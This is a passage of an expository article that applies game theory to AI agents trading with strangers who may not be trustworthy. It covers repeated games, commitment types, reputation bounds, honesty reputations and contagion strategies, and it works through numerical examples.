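# Reputation and cooperation among AI agents when some cannot be trusted

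## The problem and its basic concepts

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a firm. It searches, calls other software, negotiates and increasingly makes payments. Many of these tasks require it to deal with agents that somebody else runs, which raises the old economic problem of dealing with strangers who may not keep a bargain. The other agent may have been created a minute ago, have no known owner, and pursue an undisclosed goal. Game theorists have studied cooperation under this kind of uncertainty since the early 1980s, and computer scientists have studied networks with faulty or hostile members for about as long. The central question in both fields is how much harm a few untrustworthy participants can do, and what the others must know about one another to limit it.

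### One purchase from a stranger

Suppose a research agent needs a cleaned data set, and an agent it has never met offers to prepare one for a small fee. The two might use a payment protocol called x402. In the exchange described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, the seller's server states its terms, the buyer returns a signed authorisation, and the server reports that the payment has settled. None of these steps checks the data set. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, that settlement shows only that a transfer took place, so a provider can collect a valid payment for a wrong result or for none. *TessPay* (2026) describes the same problem, that users now pay first and assume the agent will perform, and proposes a system that verifies work before paying for it.

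The buyer could sue the agent's owner. *The Agent Economy* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that courts are no help because nobody can sue software or compel it to testify. But somebody must first find the owner, and Zhang and colleagues note that current systems authenticate a key or an account without establishing who is responsible for it.

In a numerical example of the deal, the buyer holds the fee and the seller holds the work, each worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other side. Each side's payoffs are on its own scale, and the argument does not require comparing the two. An agent cooperates by handing over what it holds and defects by keeping it. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

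| | Seller delivers | Seller withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Buyer withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer does better by withholding the fee whether the seller delivers (4 against 3) or withholds (1 against 0), and the seller likewise does better by withholding whatever the buyer does. So if each agent makes its best move, both get 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation to be the only defector (here 4), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the "sucker" payoff of the only cooperator (0).

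The table assumes that both sides move at once. Under x402 the buyer pays first, but the exchange still fails. A seller that already has the fee gets 3 by delivering the work and 4 by withholding it, so it withholds the work. A buyer that foresees this gets 0 by paying and 1 by keeping the fee, so it does not pay. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's labour.

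### Repetition, patience and the folk theorem

Repeated dealings change the incentives because a seller that cheats today can lose tomorrow's business. But the effect depends on how the dealings end. If both sides know they will trade exactly ten times, withholding is the better move in the tenth deal because nothing follows it. The ninth deal then cannot affect the tenth, so both sides withhold in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and it requires both sides to know which deal is the last.

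The usual model lets the game continue after each round with a fixed probability δ. δ also stands for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice between these readings makes little mathematical difference. A δ near 1 describes an agent that is patient, or one that expects to keep trading for a long time.

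Suppose both agents play grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every period, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects today earns 4 now and 1 in every later period, because the other side never cooperates again:

4 + δ / (1 − δ).

If we multiply both payoffs by (1 − δ), cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) uses the same payoffs and reaches the same threshold. For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

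One third is a low threshold, because a relationship that continues with probability 1/3 after each deal lasts an average of one and a half deals. The threshold rises when cooperation yields less. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in games of this kind, sets the reward at 2, the temptation at 3 and the punishment at 1, for which the formula gives 1/2.

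When δ is high enough, the two grim triggers form a Nash equilibrium. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) defines this as a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) from which no player can profit by deviating alone. The threat to defect forever is also credible, because once a defection has occurred, each player's best reply to the other's permanent defection is to defect permanently too. John Nash described grim trigger in comments on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950.

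Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, at any δ. More generally, the folk theorem states that if players are patient enough, almost any average payoff above the level that the others can force on a player (here 1) arises in some equilibrium. For example, for any given share of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the agents cooperate with each other in that share. The theorem therefore shows that patient rational agents can cooperate, but it does not show whether they will.

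The calculation above also assumes that each agent sees every move of the other and knows that the other cares about the future. Maor and Solan drop the second assumption, and cooperation can then fail even between two patient agents, because an agent that thinks the other is probably impatient has a reason to defect in the first round.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Grim trigger is a form of direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated it. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is a milder form. Both work only if the partner comes back, which may be why customers leave better tips in local restaurants than in distant ones. A research agent that buys one data set and never returns cannot reward or punish the seller in this way.

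Under indirect reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated others. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) credits an influential version, image scoring, to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who in 1998 modelled a large community whose members meet at random and see their partners' past actions. A seller then has a reason to cooperate with a buyer it will never meet again, as long as it expects future buyers to know how it behaved.

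Reputation can keep a seller honest only if enough buyers know how it has behaved. An agent's record is the information about its past that a new partner can see. Suppose the seller meets a new buyer in each period, a share q of buyers look at the record, and those who find a failed delivery refuse to pay. An honest seller earns 3 per deal. A seller that has cheated once has no good record left to protect, so it keeps cheating. It then earns 1 from each buyer who looked and 4 from each who did not, or 4 − 3q on average. The same comparison as before now shows that honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when qδ ≥ 1/3. If only a third of buyers look, cheating is more profitable however patient the seller is.

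If a record lists only an agent's actions, an agent that refused to cooperate with a known cheat is marked "defected", just as the cheat is. A longer record, which includes whom the agent was facing and how that partner had behaved before, lets a reader distinguish punishment from exploitation. Tewolde and colleagues report no consensus on whether records should include this detail. People seem to judge by simple rules that ignore it, but in theory it can help to discipline agents that never punish anyone.

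### Why a promise is not enough

To spare everyone this trouble, a seller could announce that it always delivers. Such an announcement is what Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, calls "cheap talk", meaning communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. It also carries no information, because honest and dishonest sellers both have reason to make it. If the buyer believes it and pays, an honest seller gets 3 instead of 1 and a dishonest one gets 4 instead of 1.

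Talk can be useful when agents have no motive to lie, as when two agents only want to use the same file format and tell each other which one they will choose. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes. The laboratory experiments in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* are consistent with this. Messages worked better than seeing the partner's previous action when the structure of the game made the messages credible, and worse when it did not. A one-off purchase from a stranger also lacks a structure that makes messages credible.

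An agent's stated strategy is credible when something binds the agent to it or reveals what the agent does. Escrow is one way to bind an agent. *The Agent Economy* describes a scheme in which a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) holds the buyer's deposit and releases it once the seller submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the task. The scheme is limited to what such a proof can show. A contract can check that a certain computation ran, but proving that someone cleaned a data set well is much harder.

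Agents could also let each other read their code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Peter Danielson's work on game-playing programs that can read and run one another before they move. Some pairs of these programs loop forever and never move. A more practical worry is that a seller could display one program and run another.

So buyers usually have to judge by past behaviour, and what they can infer from it depends on the kind of agent that produced it.

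### Three models of an untrustworthy agent

In game theory, an agent's type is the private information that determines how it behaves, either its goal or a strategy it is bound to follow. The other agents start with a prior, which is the probability they assign to each type before seeing any behaviour. A rational type chooses its strategy to maximise its own expected payoff. The models below differ in what they replace a trustworthy, rational agent with.

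*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies games in which some players may be commitment types, who always take the same action. The simplest bad type always defects. Mailath stresses that behaviour defines such a type, not payoffs, so no reward or threat changes what it does. A commitment type can also behave well, like a firm that always makes a high effort. The model suits a crude scam script or a broken agent. It is also easy to calculate with, which helps in large populations, where theorists study contagion strategies that make each victim of a defection defect in turn.

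**An unknown utility.** *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) questions whether fixed behaviour is plausible, because it is unclear what reasonable payoffs would produce it. The paper instead has every type maximise its own payoff. Such an agent responds to incentives, but the other agents do not know which ones. The seller may care little about future trade, or it may secretly work for the buyer's competitor. Maor and Solan's players are a mild case because only their patience, δ, is unknown. A player whose δ is below 1/3 always defects because that is its best choice, and it would stop if it valued the future more.

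**Arbitrary behaviour.** Computer scientists who design systems of unreliable machines often allow for Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way, including the most damaging. The designer assumes no goal for these agents and no prior probabilities for their behaviour, and seeks a guarantee that holds whatever a limited number of them do. In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, for example, up to t Byzantine agents cannot hurt the others, and coalitions of up to k agents cannot gain by deviating.

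An agent that intends to cooperate may still defect by accident, because it crashes before it delivers or misreads what its partner did. Under grim trigger, one such accident ends cooperation for good. If two players use tit for tat and make the wrong move 1% of the time, each error sets off a long chain of retaliation. Over a long game, their average payoff falls to that of players who choose at random, which is 2 in the purchase example. The standard remedy is to forgive some defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Molander's formula for the share to forgive, which is two in three with the payoffs used here. Against an agent that forgives this often, a fixed defector averages 3 per round, as much as an honest partner would, while the forgiving agent averages 1/3 and would have done better to refuse all trade.

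Suppose the seller of the data set took the fee and delivered nothing. If it is a fixed defector, it will do the same to every later buyer, whatever they offer. If it had an accident, it will almost certainly deliver next time. A buyer who considers only these two possibilities can quickly learn which is true. If 1 seller in 100 always defects and the other 99 each fail in 1 deal out of 100, the probability that this seller is a defector is about 50% after one failure and 99% after two in a row.

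When the seller's utility is unknown, the forecast of its behaviour depends on the next deal. The seller will probably withhold again if the terms are the same, but it may deliver if the fee is larger or if more buyers read its record. It may also deliver for a while to earn trust and exploit it later, a pattern of building and milking a reputation that *Trust and Betrayals* analyses. This possibility makes twenty good deliveries weaker evidence of future delivery than they seem.

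A buyer cannot predict how a Byzantine seller will behave, so it can only limit how much it stands to lose. The seller might deliver faithfully from now on, or it might serve one buyer and cheat another so that the two buyers' reports conflict.

### Theorems, experiments and field measurements

A theorem applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents not yet built. It can also prove that no strategy would sustain cooperation under given conditions, which no number of trials could do. But deployed agents may not meet the assumptions. A language model, for example, may not pursue a stable payoff or weigh future payoffs by a roughly constant discount factor δ.

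Experiments test behaviour directly. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, have language models play games with stated payoffs, so they can add one condition, such as access to a partner's history, and compare the results with those of the unmodified game. An experimenter can also plant a defector and so know for certain which agent cannot be trusted, which participants in a real market rarely know. The findings may not hold for other prompts, payoffs or models, including newer ones.

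Field measurements come from deployed registries, which are public directories where agents list their services and collect ratings. These measurements can show what operators do when there is money to be made, including forms of manipulation that no experimenter thought to include. They usually don't show whether a service was delivered. A blockchain holds proof that a payment went through, but Zhang and colleagues observe that evidence of the service's outcome sits in separate logs or receipts that are only loosely linked to the payment. A researcher may therefore be unable to check whether a seller with a perfect score ever delivered anything.

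## Theory for two parties: trust when one side's type is unknown

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a game of known length only if each agent is certain that the other is rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that slight doubt about the other's rationality can sustain cooperation for almost all of a long game.

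### A small chance of tit for tat

A buyer and a seller play the purchase game, with its payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a fixed number of times, and each adds up its payoffs without discounting. The buyer believes there is a small probability q that the seller is a commitment type that can only play tit for tat, and that otherwise the seller is rational. To simplify the arithmetic, we subtract 1, the payoff of mutual defection, from every payoff. A round of mutual cooperation is then worth 2 to each side, a lone defector gains 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1.

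A rational seller that defects when tit for tat would have cooperated gives itself away. Both sides then know that both are rational, backward induction applies to the rounds that remain, and each earns 0 from then on. So the seller can gain at most 3 by such a defection. Kreps and colleagues compare this with what it can gain by cooperating:

1. With n rounds left, the buyer can cooperate until the seller first defects and then defect forever. This earns 2n against tit for tat and loses at most 1 against a rational seller, so the buyer can expect at least 2qn − 1.
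2. If the buyer itself defected in the last round, it must first sit through one round of retaliation. Its guarantee falls to 2q(n − 1) − 2.
3. A rational seller can copy tit for tat, which leaves the buyer no worse off than the seller's equilibrium strategy would. The seller's own total then stays within 4 of the buyer's, because a tit-for-tat player never falls behind by more than one exploited round. The seller can therefore expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 6.
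4. A seller that cooperates now loses at most 1 in this round and has the guarantee from step 3 for the rest, which makes 2q(n − 2) − 7 in all. This is more than 3 whenever n is greater than 5/q + 2.

If q is 1%, the rational seller behaves exactly like tit for tat as long as more than 502 rounds remain. If q is 10%, the figure is 52. Neither number depends on the length of the game. The buyer may still defect early in some equilibria, but only a limited number of times. In equilibria where no other equilibrium would be better for both sides, nobody defects until 503 rounds remain, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the two cooperate for about the first 9,500. Cooperation probably lasts even longer, since the bound is loose. Kreps and colleagues give a case in which their formula allows for ten rounds of defection at the end, although only one would be expected.

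Cooperation can arise even when the buyer knows that the seller is rational and not a tit-for-tat type. If the seller is unsure whether the buyer knows this, it plays tit for tat in the hope of deceiving the buyer, and the buyer plays along because it profits from doing so. Similar arguments apply at higher levels of knowledge. Cooperation unravels only when the seller's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

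But not every doubt about the seller helps. Suppose the unusual seller has no fixed strategy but prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. If only the buyer is unsure of its partner's type, both sides defect throughout. If each side thinks the other might have this preference, they can cooperate until near the end in one equilibrium, but other equilibria have no cooperation. This preference is less effective than a tit-for-tat strategy because an agent that has it must still expect cooperation before it cooperates, whereas a tit-for-tat machine cooperates first whatever it expects.

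### What a patient seller can guarantee itself

In an open market, one seller may stay for years while each buyer comes once. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved the central result for this case, usually called the Fudenberg–Levine bound, in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. The simultaneous purchase game cannot illustrate it, because a one-time buyer does best to withhold the fee whatever it thinks of the seller. Mailath instead uses the product-choice game, in which a firm chooses high or low effort and a customer simultaneously chooses a high-priced or a low-priced product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

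| | Customer buys high-priced | Customer buys low-priced |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm gains 1 by choosing low effort whatever the customer does, so in a single encounter it chooses low effort, the customer buys the low-priced product, and both get 1. If the firm could commit to high effort in advance, the customer would buy the high-priced product and the firm would get 2. Game theorists call the fixed action a player would most like to commit to its Stackelberg action, and the resulting payoff its Stackelberg payoff.

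Now suppose the firm meets a new customer in every period, and each customer sees all the firm's past choices. If customers are certain that the firm is rational and δ is at least 1/2, then by the folk theorem every average payoff for the firm from 1 to 2 arises in some equilibrium. Suppose instead that customers assign a prior probability of 1% to the firm being a commitment type that always exerts high effort. What happens if a rational firm imitates that type?

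Let p be the probability that today's customer assigns to high effort before seeing it. The commitment type always makes high effort, so by Bayes' rule the belief in that type after high effort is the old belief divided by p. For example, if the old belief is 1% and p is 40%, the new belief is 2.5%.

The high-priced product is worth 3p to the customer on average, and the low-priced one is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A customer who chooses the low-priced product must therefore have put p at 1/2 or less. If that customer then sees high effort, the update divides the belief by p, which at least doubles it.

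Six doublings raise the probability from 1% to 64%. At 64%, the customer expects high effort with at least that probability, so it buys the high-priced product. In any equilibrium, the imitating firm therefore meets at most six customers who refuse it. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general count as the logarithm of the prior divided by the logarithm of the threshold for p, which is 6.6 here.

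The firm gets 0 from each of the six and 2 from everyone else. It does worst if all six come first, when its average payoff is 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. Since the firm could follow this plan in any equilibrium, no equilibrium can give it a lower payoff. A type to which customers assigned only a 1% probability therefore eliminates the bad equilibria, in which the firm's payoff is near 1.

| Prior on the always-high type | Most refusals | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
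|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A patient firm's guaranteed payoff depends surprisingly little on the prior and a great deal on how patient the firm is. Samuelson (2012), in *Reputations*, points out that patience makes threats stronger in the folk theorem, whereas here it makes the early losses matter less. At δ = 0.9, when the firm expects about ten customers, the guarantee is barely better than the 1 it can always get by low effort. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) likewise stresses that the result needs a player who expects, with high probability, to keep playing for very many periods.

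The bound is also a worst case. Mailath shows that, in equilibria where nobody randomises, a single refusal is enough, so the firm gets at least 2δ, or 1.98. The first time the firm exerts high effort when a rational firm would have shirked, customers conclude that it is the commitment type.

The guarantee still holds if customers consider other types as well. They may suspect that the firm works hard only until some date, but the count of six doesn't change, because it depends only on the 1% probability they assign to the always-high type. The guarantee does require that 1%. If the only commitment type customers consider is one that always makes low effort, the set of equilibria barely changes. The theory takes the prior as given, and algorithms that infer types from behaviour address only part of the question of where it should come from.

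All this protects the firm, but customers may gain much less from it. If a firm randomly makes high effort slightly more than half the time, customers still buy the high-priced product. The firm then averages almost 2.5 and the customers about 1.5, half of what steady high effort would give them. When the prior includes types that randomise in this way, a patient firm can guarantee itself nearly 2.5.

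### Buyers who pay first and partners who stay

In the product-choice game, customers see the firm's effort even when they buy the cheap product. Under x402, the buyer pays before the seller acts, so if the buyer refuses to pay, nobody finds out whether the seller would have delivered. The next buyer starts from the same 1% and refuses too. Levine and Fudenberg noted that their result needs changing when different strategies look the same from outside. *Trust and Betrayals* adds that in trust games with this order of moves, the seller's lowest equilibrium payoff is still what it would get with no trade, even when the prior includes commitment types. An honest newcomer may therefore never get to prove itself unless it can show its work without first being trusted by a buyer, for instance through free samples.

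A one-time customer who expects high effort makes its best reply, but a partner who stays for many rounds must also consider how that reply will affect later rounds. In Samuelson's example, both players would get 10 per round if player 2 always made its best reply to player 1's usual action. There is an 80% chance that player 1 is rational, a 10% chance that it always takes the usual action, and a 10% chance that it is a punisher, which takes that action until player 2 departs from an expected pattern and then punishes forever.

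The expected pattern has player 2 alternate between its best reply and a move that gives it 9 but greatly lowers player 1's payoff. This earns player 2 an average of 9.5. If it made its best reply every time, it would get 10 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 10%, or 9.1 on average. So it keeps harming player 1, which would very probably have welcomed the change. Player 1 puts up with this as long as it averages more than the 1 it would get by breaking off. Player 2 has learned what player 1 does, but any of the three types could behave this way, and only their reactions to a departure from the pattern would distinguish them.

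The prisoner's dilemma is a poor setting for simple reputations because the best fixed action to be known for is defection. Others can exploit a player known for always cooperating. This helps explain why Kreps and colleagues needed a type that retaliates.

### Reputations that fade

Customers often see only a result, which depends partly on luck. Suppose high effort produces a good result 90% of the time and low effort 50% of the time. If customers know that the firm is rational, they must sometimes punish it for bad luck, since otherwise it would shirk and blame luck. By Mailath's formula, the firm's average payoff in the product-choice game is then at most 1.75. A small prior probability on the always-high type again guarantees a patient firm an average payoff close to 2, so customers' doubt about its type helps the firm even more than under perfect observation.

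But Martin Cripps, Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that this doubt does not last. If the firm is in fact rational, the probability customers assign to the commitment type falls towards zero in every equilibrium. The theorem requires that any action can produce any result, that results still provide statistical evidence of effort, and that customers have a single best reply to the commitment type's action. The firm must also gain by departing from that action when customers reply this way. Noisy product choice meets all these conditions.

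The proof works by contradiction. Suppose customers gave the commitment type some lasting probability. Their beliefs would then have settled, which can happen only if both types produce the same results. So they would expect high effort from the rational firm too and would buy the high-priced product. But customers with settled beliefs hardly react to one more bad result, so a rational firm would cut its effort, and the two types would then produce different results.

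This is consistent with the Fudenberg–Levine bound, which applies to payoffs counted from the start of the game. A more patient firm can keep customers in doubt longer, and so earn nearly 2 on average. For any fixed δ, though, customers' belief that the firm is the commitment type eventually becomes too low to motivate effort, and only the ordinary threats of repeated play remain. When customers observe effort perfectly, a rational firm may imitate the commitment type forever.

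One remedy is to keep renewing doubt about a party's type. Samuelson describes a model in which a competent firm makes costly effort to distinguish itself from an inept one. If the firm never changes, the only equilibrium without randomisation has low effort from the start. Effort cannot last because, after enough good results, one more changes nobody's mind. If a new owner of unknown competence may take over in any period, and effort is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm keeps making the effort. Software agents fit this assumption rather well, since an operator can replace the model behind a name at any time.

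### Reputations that destroy trade

High effort in the product-choice game can only improve a firm's reputation, but Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a game in which doing the right thing damages it. A customer needs either a major or a minor repair, with equal probability, and only the firm can tell which. The right repair gives both sides a payoff of v and the wrong one gives both −w, where w is larger than v. A customer who stays away gets 0. Later customers see which repairs the firm has made, but not which ones were needed. With a small probability, the firm is a bad type that always makes the major repair.

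If v = 1 and w = 2, a customer gains 1 from a normal firm that makes the right repair and loses 0.5 on average with the bad type. The customer therefore hires the firm only if the probability that the firm is normal is at least 1/3.

A normal firm that does honest work makes the major repair half the time, and the bad type always makes it. Each major repair therefore halves the odds that the firm is normal. If customers think the firm is 45% likely to be normal, one more major repair lowers that probability to 29%, and nobody hires the firm again. A minor repair proves that the firm is normal, because the bad type never makes one. At 45%, a patient normal firm will therefore make the minor repair even when the customer needs the major one. But customers also lose 0.5 on average with a firm that always makes the minor repair, so they stay away at 45% too.

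That raises the reputation level at which customers give up, and the same reasoning then applies to firms with slightly better reputations. Samuelson reports that as δ approaches 1, even the firm's best equilibrium payoff falls to zero. If customers were certain that the firm was normal, both sides would get 1 in every period.

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) identified two features that cause the damage: customers can choose not to take part, and every action that would make them want to take part has some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. The prior in their model can also include good commitment types. Reputation need not be harmful if the Stackelberg type is likely enough, but when all commitment types are rare, the harm can persist even if the Stackelberg type is common relative to the others.

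An adviser that honestly recommends an expensive security audit faces the same problem as the repair firm if its clients never learn whether they needed the audit. A longer list of its recommendations would not help, because clients would also need to know what each case required.

### When every seller is tempted

The guarantees so far depend on a type that behaves well and is not tempted to do otherwise. *Trust and Betrayals* removes that type. A buyer first decides whether to trust the seller, and both get 0 if it does not. If it does, the seller gets 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is the seller's private cost of high effort and is always above zero. Every seller would therefore gain by cheating a buyer that trusts it, and sellers differ only in how much they would gain.

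Let the buyer gain 1 from high effort and lose 1 from low effort, so that it trusts the seller only if it expects high effort at least half the time. The best a seller could do with a binding commitment is to promise high effort exactly half the time, for a payoff of 1 − θ/2. Without one, a patient seller's highest equilibrium payoff is

(1 − θ/2) × (1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₁/2),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. With possible costs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives the last column below.

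| Seller's cost θ | Best payoff if buyers know the cost | Payoff with a binding commitment | Best payoff if buyers do not know the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The lowest-cost seller gains nothing from the buyers' doubt, because there is no better type for it to imitate. Sellers with higher costs gain by imitating it some of the time. The formula does not depend on the probability that buyers assign to each cost. As θ₁ approaches zero, every seller's best payoff approaches what it would get from a binding commitment, so the theory does not need a perfectly incorruptible type if some seller's temptation is small enough.

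In the equilibria that are best for the seller, a seller with the middle cost makes high effort in about 44% of periods, cheats in another 44% and finds no buyer in the remaining 11%. It repeatedly uses up its reputation and rebuilds it. In the equilibria that the paper constructs, its reputation during this phase depends only on how often it has made high and low effort so far. A mixed record may therefore show a buyer the deliberate policy of a rational seller rather than a run of accidents.

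These figures are upper bounds. The Fudenberg–Levine result for product choice gives a lower bound, but this model has no comparable lower bound because there is always an equilibrium in which nobody trusts the seller and everyone gets 0.

### Two agents unsure of each other's patience

When Maor and Solan's agents play the purchase game repeatedly, each is unsure of the other's discount factor, and each either plays grim trigger or always defects.

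Suppose an agent gives probability p to its partner playing grim trigger. If it cooperates and the partner turns out to be a defector, it loses 1, once. If it defects against a willing partner, it gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, a net loss of 2δ/(1 − δ) − 1. Weighing these by their probabilities shows that it should cooperate when

p ≥ (1 − δ) / 2δ.

An agent with δ = 1/3 needs to be certain that its partner is trustworthy. The required probability falls to 50% at δ = 1/2, about 17% at 3/4, and 0.5% at 0.99, so a very patient agent can reasonably try almost any partner once.

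The partner makes the same calculation, so p depends on what the partner believes, which depends on what it thinks the first agent believes, and so on. The same facts can therefore produce several equilibria. Suppose each agent's discount factor is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability. In one equilibrium, agents at 1/2 and 3/4 cooperate, so two random agents both cooperate 4 times in 9. In another, agents at 1/2 defect because they expect one another to, so only agents at 3/4 cooperate and two random agents both cooperate 1 time in 9.

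Small doubts can also spread. Suppose each agent knows its partner's discount factor with only a tiny error, equally likely in either direction. An agent whose own discount factor is just above 1/3 thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that its partner's is below 1/3. It would need to be almost certain of its partner's cooperation to cooperate itself, so it defects. Agents with slightly higher discount factors expect those defections and defect too. This continues up to 1/2, where a 50% chance that the partner will cooperate is enough. However small the error, agents between 1/3 and 1/2 that would have cooperated under full information now defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation comes close to the full-information case, at least in an approximate equilibrium, if agents are nearly certain of the discount factors, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on at every level.

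An agent can sometimes reveal its type by accepting an early loss. Maor and Solan give an example in which one agent has a δ of 1/2 and its partner has a δ of either 1/2 (patient) or 1/4 (impatient), with 1/4 more likely. The first agent is too pessimistic about its partner's patience for both to cooperate immediately. But there is an equilibrium in which the first agent defects in round one while a patient partner cooperates, and both cooperate forever after that. The patient partner gets a total of 3 this way and 2 if it defects. An impatient partner would get at most 1.08 by cooperating in round one and cheating later, compared with 1.33 by simply defecting, so cooperation in round one shows that the partner is patient.

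### A reputation for keeping one's word

Any type can make an announcement without giving anything up, so an announcement alone cannot separate types as that gesture does. Over many periods, however, others can check announcements against actions. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a patient firm that builds a reputation for doing whatever it said it would do.

At the start of each period, the firm privately learns its current costs and gets some information about which actions it will be able to take. It then announces an action. The customer hears the announcement and sees whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period, but not what it announced or did in those periods. Then both act. An honest type chooses announcements in its own interest but must carry them out whenever it can. An opportunistic type may announce anything and take any feasible action.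 Customers initially assign a positive probability to the firm being the honest type.

A reputation for honesty is valuable when circumstances change. In their example, a customer gains 2 by trusting a firm that supplies high quality, loses 3 by trusting one that supplies low quality, and gets 0 by staying away. Supplying high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when its costs are low and −1 when they are high, and the two are equally likely. A reputation for always supplying high quality is therefore worth nothing on average. A firm with a reputation for honesty can announce high quality when costs are low and earn 1. When costs are high, it can admit to low quality, and it earns 0 because the customer stays away. It averages 0.5, before allowing for periods in which it cannot do what it would like.

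Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient firm of either type gets at least approximately this kind of payoff, the best it could achieve by binding itself, in every equilibrium. Their theorem has two main conditions:

- Every possible set of feasible actions must occur with some probability. Sometimes the firm can supply only high quality, sometimes only low, and sometimes either.
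- When it makes its announcement, the firm must know with high probability what it will be able to do. Where it is unsure, each action that seems available must carry some risk of failing.

The firm benefits from occasionally having no choice. Random constraints force the honest type to make every announcement now and then, so no announcement rules out honesty. If the firm could always choose freely, the honest type might never announce high quality, and customers could then take that announcement to mean the firm is an opportunist. There are equilibria of this kind in which both types earn 0.

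The rest of the proof resembles the Fudenberg–Levine argument, which counts surprises. A customer who ignores a promise of high quality must think the firm quite likely to break it, so a kept promise raises the belief that the firm is honest. If the firm always knows what it can do, customers ignore such promises only a limited number of times. If it sometimes has to break a promise it meant to keep, its reputation can fall even while it behaves well, and the number of bad periods has no limit. But their share of the discounted total shrinks towards zero as forced breaches become rarer. The theorem also assumes that the constraints on the firm are independent from one period to the next. Fudenberg and colleagues do not know whether it holds when constraints persist, as an outage or a shortage of computing power might.

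Customers can therefore learn from a kept promise how well a seller's words predict its actions, whereas high effort is evidence about one action. A seller known for high effort loses that reputation the first time it makes low effort, even for a good reason. But a seller that announces poor work and then does poor work improves its record for honesty, and customers can use that record to judge its next announcement about something else. Whether language models keep their word in this sense has to be tested experimentally.

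A longer record can weaken the effect. When customers see every past announcement and action, a seller must both make the announcements an honest type would make and keep them. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an example in which the honest type mostly announces low quality. An opportunistic seller that promises high quality and delivers it then looks less honest, and in some periods customers' odds that it is honest halve. In equilibrium it earns 1.75, compared with nearly 2 under a binding commitment. The theorem still holds if customers see details of only a limited number of past periods, or if reports about kept and broken promises contain errors. This favours a simple permanent tally over a complete archive, although the case against the archive rests on one equilibrium of a constructed example.

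Honesty also does little to help a customer who cannot tell which action it needs. The theorem fails when the customer's payoff depends on circumstances that only the firm observes. For example, a repair firm can announce a major repair, carry it out and keep a perfect record for honesty, while the customer still cannot tell whether the car needed the repair.

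## Theory for large anonymous populations with a few fixed defectors

An agent can have a reputation only if others can recognise it. Suppose that 10,000 agents meet in random pairs every round to play the purchase game, and that each agent sees what happens in its own deals but never learns who its partner was. A cheat will not meet the same partner again for about 10,000 rounds on average, and the partner would not recognise it, so nobody can single out the cheat for punishment. But in the early 1990s, economists showed that such a population can still cooperate if its members respond to a defection by punishing everyone they meet.

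### Contagion strategies

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can cooperate even when each member knows only its own experience. Each agent cooperates until either side defects in one of its deals, and from then on it defects against everyone. Game theorists call this a contagion strategy, and it applies grim trigger to a whole community.

An agent that defects "infects" its partner, and in the next round both defect against new partners. The number of infected agents roughly doubles every round until few healthy ones are left. In a population of 10,000, about four in five agents are infected after 14 rounds and nearly all after 16. In a population of a million, the same spread takes only about seven more rounds.

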